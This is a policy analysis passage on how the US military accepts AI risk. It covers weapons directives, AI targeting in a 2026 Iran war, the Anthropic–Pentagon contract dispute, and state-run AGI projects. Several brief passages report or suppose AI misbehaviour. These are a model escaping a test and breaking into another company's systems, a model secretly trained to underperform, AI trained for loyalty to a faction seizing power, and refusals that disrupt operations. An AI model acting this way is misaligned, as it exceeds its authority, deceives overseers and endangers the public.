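The nuclear limits also cover only detonations that happen without the right signals, so a president who ordered a launch because of a false warning would not breach them. A Pentagon official, Carl Walske, set out the limits in 1968. More than 20 years later, an expert panel reported in *Nuclear weapon safety* that most of the weapons the military still kept in service would need modification to comply, and that some lacked the data for a credible safety analysis.

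The earliest nuclear limits were looser. FAS's *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* describes a 1957 report by Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, which built on an army study of acceptable accident rates. The army based its limits on a comparison between accidental explosions and the peacetime disasters that people already lived with. According to Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*, the army concluded that a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a hydrogen bomb going off in the United States would be acceptable.

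The analysts doubted that any such figure should apply in a full-scale war, when the enemy would do far more damage than accidents. Any rate that did not seriously hamper operations would then be acceptable. The defence secretary's instruction to weigh AI risks as if at war follows the same logic, but he applied it before a war had begun.

### The review for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has a separate rule for weapons that can choose and attack targets without further human involvement. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and last revised it in full in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive doesn't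 ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack.

Some of these weapons need approval from three senior officials at two stages, before formal development and before use in the field. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

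The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, which addresses the weakness in the gun's simulations. But it tells developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures without setting a maximum for either. It also exempts several kinds of weapon, including many that act on their own, under an operator's supervision, to defend a base against sudden attacks. The drone-killing gun would probably be exempt, even though its operator might have only seconds to stop it. In November 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also moved to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons generally (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

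It is hard to tell how strict the review is because little about it is public. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the department had waived the review for any that did. If none met the criteria, the review may have deterred people from proposing such weapons, or they may have designed weapons to fit the exemptions. A law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI policies, now requires the department to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and explain the reason for it.

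The rule is also changing. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and then review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. An annual review could keep the rule up to date, but it also gives each administration regular chances to loosen it. Congress may limit that freedom. A Senate committee has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

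### Judging risks as if at war

Hegseth's Department of War memorandum of 9 January 2026, which put speed ahead of perfect alignment, changed the incentives of everyone involved in these procedures. Under the heading "Speed Wins", it orders officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI and report the results monthly. Other measures track how much people use each system and how it affects their missions, and these are meant to be the main basis for future funding. None of the measures directly counts accidents.

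He also told staff to "approach risk tradeoffs" as if the country were at war. But a risk worth taking in wartime may not be worth taking in peacetime. Suppose a month of testing would remove a fault in the gun that would otherwise kill two friendly aircrew. If enemy drones are killing three soldiers a month whom the gun could save, the army loses fewer people by using it untested. If nobody is attacking, using it untested would kill two aircrew and save no one, yet an army that acted as if it were at war would still accept that risk.

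Hegseth could reply that a country that waits until a war starts will begin it with worse weapons, or that visible progress may deter an enemy from attacking. Either could be a good reason to hurry, but the calculation would differ from the wartime one. The delay would have to be long enough to affect who wins or whether a war starts, and a month of testing rarely is. In this case war did come quickly, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

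The memorandum's 30-day deadline for fielding new commercial models matters less for office work, where a mistake does little harm, than for military operations. One of the memorandum's seven priority projects aims to use AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. The engineers in the example would have to restart their three million simulations with each new model.

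Safety rules are also among the obstacles that officials can now remove. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" as a possible blocker. MIL-STD-882E and the rules on who signs for each risk are department policy, not statute, so the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive them. The law requires some independent testing, but in May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees it to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size.

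The under secretary for research set up the board. Since August 2025, the under secretary has also supervised the chief digital and AI officer, who is responsible for the safe use of AI across the department. The under secretary is also one of the three officials who approve the development of autonomous weapons. The same person is therefore in charge of removing obstacles and of much of the system meant to impose them when necessary.

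### The office that checks

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined that system in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* covers "Responsible AI", the department's programme for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for the programme contained 64 tasks. By February 2026 the department reported 378 uses of AI, but the office overseeing Responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

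That is one person for every 126 uses, which somewhat overstates the problem because the armed services and defence agencies do most of the work themselves, while the central office mainly provides guidance and tools. Coordination was also weak. Four years after the plan, the forum where officials discuss Responsible AI still lacked basic rules on who does what and how often it should meet, and GAO recommended that the chief digital and AI officer set them. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

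GAO treats safety work as a way to speed up adoption, because soldiers will more readily use a system they have reason to trust. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) make a similar argument in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. They support removing outdated rules but think the department has not built up the staff and testing capacity that rapid adoption requires. The department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. NSPM-11 made reliability and control one of its four main aims but named no office responsible for them and provided no money.

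Their evidence suggests that removing barriers doesn't automatically produce working systems. It doesn't show that a lack of safety work caused the missed deadline, because new projects often run late and the department hasn't explained the delay.

### Do commanders reject unreliable weapons?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, has argued that armed forces have strong reasons to avoid weapons they can't control, including the danger to their own troops. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's research chief has complained that the department used too little AI, which offers some support for this view. But bureaucracy and old computer systems may explain the low use just as well as caution does.

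In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for CNAS, former US navy secretary Richard Danzig accepts that the United States has good reasons to seek better technology than its rivals, but denies that superiority is the same as security. Complex and unfamiliar technologies produce accidents, unexpected interactions and opportunities for sabotage, so he expects the military to lose control of some of what it creates. A technological lead can deter attacks without preventing these accidents. Rivals also tend to copy new technology, sometimes with lower safety standards, so the country that develops it first may face dangers from their versions as well as its own.

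Scharre accepts that armed forces want reliable weapons, but he warned in Foreign Affairs in 2019 that a perceived race could push countries to deploy unsafe AI. Annett and Giordano, who work at the Pentagon's National Defense University, likewise think competition can make institutions less willing to evaluate AI thoroughly.

Both views can be right because commanders learn mainly from failures they see. Suppose an AI system causes a disaster once in 10,000 uses, and each of 500 commanders uses it 100 times. Each commander has a 99% chance of never seeing a disaster and will probably conclude the system is safe. But the chance of at least one disaster across all 500 commanders is also more than 99%. Commanders are good at rejecting a rifle that jams every week, but their experience is a poor guide to rare failures. It is an even poorer guide when the victims are civilians in another country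 or when the harm comes from a rival's reaction.

Surveys suggest that distrust doesn't always lead officers to reject a weapon either. In 2023, Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, ran an experiment with officers at the army and navy war colleges, who are often the next decade's commanders and planners. He described AI-enabled weapons that differed in how the military would use them and whether humans or machines oversaw them. These details affected the officers' trust, but officers could support adopting a weapon they did not trust. This may be because they believed rivals would adopt it anyway, a belief that would weaken the safeguard Horowitz describes.

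For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a military setting and let them see advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were civilians who faced no real danger, so trained officers may behave differently. But a department that wants to give AI to three million people will have many users who know only a little about it.

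### AI in the Iran war

The 2026 war with Iran was the largest test so far of using AI to choose targets. Kane and Chaudhry report that the US military used Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The pace was more than double that at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US forces carried out 13,000 strikes over 38 days. Maven can now reportedly help produce 5,000 targets in a day.

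Processing targets faster leaves less time to check each one. With 50 checkers on duty around the clock, each of 1,000 targets a day could get 72 minutes of checking, but each of 5,000 could get only about 14. Unless the military adds checkers or uses software for some of the checking, a human who formally approves every strike may have little chance to catch a mistake.

During the war, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, a failure to heed warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

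These accounts may not conflict. If the military's records wrongly listed the school as a military site, software that read the records correctly would still have recommended a strike on it. Outdated records can cause such mistakes without AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because the planners had used old maps. AI could also have contributed in Minab if it made the evidence for the target look stronger than it was, or if the pace of the campaign left nobody time to act on a warning. Deciding between these explanations would require a record of what the system recommended, what its users saw and how long they spent reviewing it.

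One terrible strike also can't show whether AI made the whole campaign more or less dangerous for civilians. If one strike in 1,000 hit the wrong target, 13,000 strikes would produce 13 such mistakes, and half as many strikes would produce six or seven. By making more strikes possible, AI can increase the number of victims without making any single strike less accurate. More civilians could die even if AI reduced the error rate, as long as the number of strikes rose enough. To judge AI's effect, outsiders would need error rates for this campaign and for comparable ones without AI, and the Pentagon hasn't published them.

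The war weakens one part of the argument that commanders are cautious, because they relied heavily on a new kind of system in its first major campaign, before outsiders had seen any evidence of how often it went wrong. They may have had good test results that remain secret. If so, the wartime rules worked as Hegseth intended, and outsiders cannot judge whether the risk was worth taking.

### Britain and China

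Britain's armed forces follow a stricter principle for their own equipment and must reduce its risks to life until they are as low as reasonably practicable, much as HSE requires of civilian industry. They assign each risk to a named "duty holder", who is personally accountable for keeping it tolerable. An American official also signs for a risk, but can accept it within the programme's limits on cost, schedule and performance.

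The duty holder system grew out of a faulty safety case. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The safety case that the Ministry of Defence had paid for missed the danger that destroyed the plane. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. AI developers that write safety cases could likewise assume that a model is safe because it has behaved well so far.

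For AI, the ministry issued a policy in 2022 called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* and a more detailed directive, JSP 936, in 2024. These require each part of the ministry to assess the risks of its AI projects and appoint a senior officer responsible for them. Britain rejects weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement suited to the situation, but it sets no maximum probability of failure for AI. It also wants to move quickly, and its 2025 defence review called for a digital network linking sensors and weapons by 2027. Britain's rules are more cautious than the January memorandum, but Britain hasn't yet fought a war on the scale of the Iran campaign under them.

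China's public position sounds cautious too. In a 2021 paper for the United Nations, China urged countries to keep weapons under human control and not to use AI to pursue absolute military advantage. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the ban on autonomous weapons that China backed in 2018 was narrower than it appears. It covered using the weapons but not developing them, and applied only to weapons that nobody could stop once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would have prohibited very little.

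Chinese specialists worry about many of the same problems as American ones. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI for CSET. The writers, who included military officers and defence researchers, doubted that the systems were trustworthy and feared that they could escalate a crisis. However, published articles don't show what commanders would accept in a crisis. Elsa Kania suggested in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that the Chinese military might be more willing than the American one to remove humans from decisions if doing so brought an advantage. But the Communist Party insists on tight control of its armed forces, which gives it a reason to distrust machines that act on their own.

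China hasn't published an equivalent of the January memorandum or a figure for the risk it would accept from military AI. Its armed forces haven't fought a major war since 1979, so its commanders have had fewer chances than American ones to learn in combat which of their systems fail.

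## What happens when a company's limits conflict with a military customer's demands

The Pentagon buys its most capable AI models from companies that have their own rules about how customers may use them, so for each purchase the two sides have to agree on whose limits apply. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic failed to agree, and their dispute went to two courts, which reached opposite results.

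### How a sale divides control of a model

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the two sides had divided control of Claude, which US intelligence and defence agencies have used since 2024. Anthropic protects the commercial version by training Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, running automatic checks that can intervene when someone misuses it, and making customers agree to a usage policy. The department used separate models called Claude Gov, on which the checks can't block anything and only record risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

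Anthropic also loosened its usage policy for the department. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition. Once it had delivered a model, it couldn't change how Claude behaved or switch it off. It also couldn't see what anyone asked Claude, so it might never have found out if the department had broken the policy.

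Government users can also run into restrictions meant for the public. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but the government later cited the episode in court as evidence that Claude might fail when needed.

Selling to the military also affects who is liable when a product fails. After a Marine copilot drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, the US Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that military suppliers can escape liability for a design defect under three conditions. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the supplier must have warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A general-purpose model fits this test poorly, because nobody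 specifies in detail how it should behave. But the last condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose where their products are unreliable.

Within the department, the official who signs for a hazard is responsible for accepting it. A contract that allows any lawful use removes the supplier's limit without identifying a hazard or naming anyone to sign for it. The department then has to set its own limit for each use.

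### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. In January 2026 Hegseth made this demand a general rule, giving officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. He issued the instruction in the Department of War memorandum that put speed ahead of perfect alignment.

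Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Amodei spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were understandable but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

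Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The war with Iran began a day later, and US forces used Claude to help choose targets.

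Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic stood to lose far more than its contract by refusing the department's terms. The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A $2 billion loss would be ten times the contract's maximum value. A supplier that expects this treatment has a strong reason to accept the terms even when it doubts that its product is safe for every lawful use.

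### The department's case

Voters can remove the officials who decide how the country fights, but not a company's executives. In a brief supporting the government, summarised in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. The institute added that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

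The department also worried about how such limits would work in practice. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its prohibitions. If a missile is ten minutes away, a five-minute call uses up half the time available to stop it. And if ten suppliers each had two prohibitions, military planners would have to track 20 private rules.

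The argument is weaker for autonomous weapons, because the law sets few limits on them. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department wrote and can rewrite. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, but they don't set a maximum error rate for software that does so. In practice, allowing "any lawful use" would let the department set most of the limits on these weapons.

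Congress and the courts have set firmer limits on surveillance, but they did so when watching everyone was impractical. US agencies can buy some personal data from brokers without a warrant. If an analyst needed five minutes to turn such data into a profile of one person, profiling all 340 million Americans would take about 14,000 people working full-time for a year. If an AI system could do it for one cent per person, it would cost $3.4 million. Amodei made this kind of argument to the department, writing that existing law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible. The department can reply that Congress should change the law, and that a company has no mandate to make that change by contract.

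### Anthropic's case

A developer has tested its model more than any customer has, so it may know about weaknesses that the customer doesn't. In January Amodei told Michael that Anthropic had based its proposals on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not trying to second-guess military operations. The company believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also said that it was free to decline a sale, as suppliers ordinarily are, and it repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another company.

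However, knowing where a product fails doesn't necessarily give its maker the right to forbid a particular use. An aircraft manufacturer tells the air force the speed at which the wings may break, but a pilot trying to escape a missile can still decide to exceed it. By this reasoning, Anthropic should have warned the department and let a senior official accept the risk.

A warning works only if the official who receives it takes it seriously. Hegseth had already halved the department's independent testing office, so Anthropic had some reason to doubt that a warning alone would be enough.

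### Forbidden uses and unreliable models

Both sides often treated a limit on what Claude may do as a limit on how often it may fail. In a hypothetical case, a model misidentifies 1 target in 200, and the two sides agree that an autonomous weapon must misidentify fewer than 1 in 10,000. That model would fail, but a later one could meet the standard and remove the objection. A ban on autonomous weapons would still apply, however accurate the models became.

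Anthropic based its objection to autonomous weapons mainly on reliability, so it should in principle drop the ban once a model is reliable enough. Neither Anthropic nor the department has publicly said what error rate would qualify. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is mostly about rights, so even a perfectly accurate surveillance system would worry the company. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

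The department treated Anthropic's restrictions as a reliability problem. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. The concern is reasonable, because a refusal can do as much damage as a malfunction. An AI agent that refused 1% of the steps it was asked to take would fail to finish about 10% of ten-step tasks.

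But refusals of this kind come from how a company trains its model, and the two restrictions in dispute were only in the contract, so deleting them would not have made Claude less likely to refuse an order. The department can also measure how often a model refuses, because it and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it for use.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Katsas worried that Anthropic's model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Both descriptions apply to every frontier model, so if unpredictability were reason enough to exclude a supplier, the department would have to exclude every company that makes one.

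### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that define the term differently. The older one, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product in a way that denies or disrupts its use.

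On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the section 3252 designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. She found that the government's entire justification was a four-page memo by Michael, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war. Government lawyers later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that the department couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had said to the press. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech.

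The government's own conduct also made fear of sabotage an unlikely explanation. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that Justice Department lawyers said contractors could still use Claude to write software for national security systems. An official who feared sabotage would probably not allow that. In April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports that Lin cited.

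The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sided with the department. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave more weight to the department's control over its AI supply during a war than to one company's financial losses. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

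According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter under the 2018 law. He reasoned that although Anthropic could not alter a model it had already delivered, it shaped the next one through training, and the department could not keep using old models forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked.

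The majority's point about new versions is sound, because a supplier could change a model's behaviour in ways that short tests miss. This matters especially for a department that wants the latest models within 30 days of release. But the ruling lets the department punish open restrictions, which are the easiest kind to plan around. A company that secretly trained its model to perform poorly at a task it disapproved of would be much more dangerous to a commander than one that stated its objection in the contract.

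On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November. At the start of December, the wider bans therefore remained struck down, but the department could still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

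### What other suppliers accepted

Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified systems. It agreed that the department could use them for all lawful purposes, but said its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, limits similar to those Anthropic had insisted on.

OpenAI's published contract language is less strict than that declaration. It bars the department from letting the model independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require human approval of every attack, so OpenAI's clause could permit a weapon that Anthropic's policy would have prohibited. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so loosening the directive later would not loosen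 the contract.

The two companies' terms on surveillance are closer. After criticism, OpenAI and the department added a clause within days that bars intentional surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from brokers. Because the clause covers only intentional surveillance, it still leaves room for the department to collect information about Americans while pursuing someone else.

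OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards. It runs its models in the cloud instead of installing them on weapons, keeps control of its own safety filters and involves staff with security clearances in the work. These measures could let OpenAI detect or prevent misuse that Anthropic would never have seen. But a model in the cloud can still choose targets for a weapon it can communicate with. In an internal message that The Information published, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater".

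If OpenAI's description is accurate, the company has more power to interrupt military work than Anthropic had, because it controls the filters on the running model and can block a request, whereas Anthropic could not see requests at all. The department nevertheless accepted OpenAI and excluded Anthropic. This suggests that it cared less about whether a supplier could technically deny service than about whether the supplier claimed a contractual right to forbid a lawful use.

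Other companies also accepted broad terms. xAI reportedly agreed in February to all lawful uses on classified systems. The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to let its models be used for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly gave Google no veto over lawful operations. It reportedly included a statement that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but a statement of intended use is closer to a warning than to a prohibition.

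Competition made Anthropic's refusal less effective. As long as one capable supplier accepts the department's terms, a rival's restrictions change who supplies the model but not what the military can do with it. The department would have found it harder to dismiss a position shared by its suppliers. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court, but in a personal capacity, while their employers sold to the department.

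### Do AI companies weaken military safety standards?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue against relying on AI companies' idea of safety at all. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that engineers in a democracy should estimate risks and let society decide which are acceptable. Nobody has made that decision for AI, so the companies have set their own standards.

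In engineering, a system is safe if it is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm in a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have replaced this definition with general questions about whether a model follows human intentions or has dangerous abilities. The companies have also borrowed terms such as "safety case" without adopting the demanding requirements behind them. A military official who hears that a model has a safety case may wrongly assume that it meets an established standard.

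Engineers rate the reliability of protective systems by safety integrity level. A system at the lowest level may fail up to 1 in 10 times when someone needs it, and one at the highest level at most 1 in 10,000 times. To be 95% confident that a system meets the highest level, an engineer would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. A model's perfect score on a 1,000-question test of general knowledge would not provide this kind of evidence.

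The events of 2026 fit only part of this argument. Khlaaf and Myers West expected AI companies to promote military adoption at the expense of reliability. But in the dispute over autonomous weapons, Anthropic said its own model was too unreliable, while the department wanted the restriction removed. The department had also failed to update its own safety standard for AI and had made it easier to waive, so Anthropic was not replacing a stricter military test that was ready to use.

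The paper also dismisses fears about models acting on their own as speculative. That view was easier to defend in 2025 than after July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. Whether a model stays within its instructions is now also a safety question in the engineers' sense, because a model that exceeds them can damage its surroundings.

The argument applies much better to the uses that Anthropic allowed. Anthropic had no objection to Claude suggesting targets for people to approve, and the military used it that way on a huge scale in Iran. Such a system can contribute to a fatal mistake without being an autonomous weapon, so using it requires evidence of how often it is wrong about targets and how often its users notice. Neither Anthropic nor the department has published such figures. Hegseth's memorandum used the AI industry's term "alignment"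 to describe the danger.

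## Whether a state-run AI project would take fewer risks than a company

A government that owned its most capable AI models would not have to argue with a supplier about how to use them, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. It could also cancel a dangerous model without worrying about a share price. But a state can take over AI development in several ways, and not all of them would make development more careful.

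### Four kinds of state project

The mildest option is for a government to take a large stake in existing companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The government would get equal representation on each company's board and could block decisions that harm the public, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *美参议员桑德斯* (2026). President Trump has also expressed interest in public stakes (PYMNTS, *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes*, 2026). Ackerman wants to take the companies out of private hands altogether (*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, 2026).

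Owning shares does not by itself make a government more careful. In the earlier example, the company broke even at a 50% chance of catastrophe. A government fund with half the shares would have half the gain and half the loss, so it would also break even at 50%. To be more careful than the company, the government's directors would have to count the harm to everyone else, which might be hard if voters expected dividends. Sanders has argued that the public will gain as the companies grow.

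A centralised national project would replace competing companies with one organisation. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form such a project might take, in which the government would use the Defense Production Act to send AI chips to a desert compound, where top researchers would try to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

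A military programme could take the same form, but officers would run it and its main purpose would be to defeat an adversary. The original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was an army programme, although universities and private companies did much of the work.

In an international project, several governments would develop AI together, much as European countries jointly run the CERN physics laboratory. The research organisation Forethought tentatively considers such a project feasible and desirable, and its paper *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty.

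### Why a state project might be more careful

A state project has no investors waiting for a return, so it does not have to sell one model to pay for the next. It could also end the race between domestic companies. If five developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them would is 23%. A single project with a 20% chance would be four times as dangerous as any one of those companies but still safer than all five together.

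Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging companies into one project may reduce risk-taking less than expected. Teams inside one project can still compete with each other, and regulators can restrain several companies without merging them. Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful, because they can examine each other's systems and may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

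A government could also take more time if it had a large enough lead over other countries. Suppose the leading American company is 24 months from building a dangerous system and China is 30 months away. If merging all American computing power cut the American time to 20 months, the project could spend ten months on safety instead of six and still finish first. But if China responded by merging its own projects and cut its time to 26 months, the American lead would be six months again, and both countries would reach the dangerous system four months earlier.

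Forethought thinks this kind of response is likely. It also warns that a project founded to beat China might find it politically hard to pause at the crucial moment, no matter how large its lead.

A single state-run project might also be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend than five projects would, and it could get more help from intelligence agencies. But it would be a more valuable target, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought expects that a single project's models would be harder to steal but that thieves would try harder. It sees no reason in principle why a government could not protect several companies.

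### Why it might be less careful

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a national AI project in the United States to alarm rivals. Satellites could easily spot its compound, and an enemy could attack it. China would have reason to act before the project finished, whether it expected the United States to succeed and dominate China or to lose control of the AI. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back because the others could sabotage its project.

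*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other country's armed forces, then losing control of it would also threaten the country that built it. The AI would have to improve very quickly to give one country such an advantage, since rivals could keep up with slower progress. Theorists consider a loss of control most likely when AI improves rapidly. Katzke and Futerman conclude that, on these assumptions, each country should prefer mutual restraint and race only if it expects the other to.

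This is a stronger argument against racing for supremacy than against public ownership. China could feel just as threatened by a private American company on the verge of superintelligence, because the US government could take or buy the company's models. But an official project would make the government's intentions harder to deny.

An international project that included China would avoid much of this danger if nobody cheated. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that countries could check whether others were keeping to an agreement. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That assumption fits poorly with how companies work in 2026, when they train their most capable models in commercial data centres and sell them to the public.

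Joint projects can also be slow. ITER, an international fusion reactor under construction in France, was originally due to start operating in 2016 and is now due to start research in 2034. Such a delay might make AI safer if every capable country belonged to the project, but it would give any country outside the project time to get ahead.

Katzke and Futerman worry that secrecy would exclude the public from decisions about a project that could transform the country. Mistakes would also be harder to find in a national project than at private companies, which publish some test results and have rivals with the skill to dispute them. A national project would have no domestic rivals, and classification rules could make it a crime for staff to reveal a problem.

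The government would also be supervising itself. After the Second World War, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1974 Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies, partly because critics thought the promotion had weakened the regulation. A state AI project would need a similarly independent regulator, with the authority to stop the work and staff cleared to see all of it.

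Even if a state project avoided accidents, it could put an unprecedented amount of power in a few people's hands. Forethought fears that a small group could secretly train the project's AI to be loyal to them, or use it to seize control of the government. Such a plot would be harder to detect with fewer independent experts. Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly because of this danger, but it stresses that this is very uncertain.

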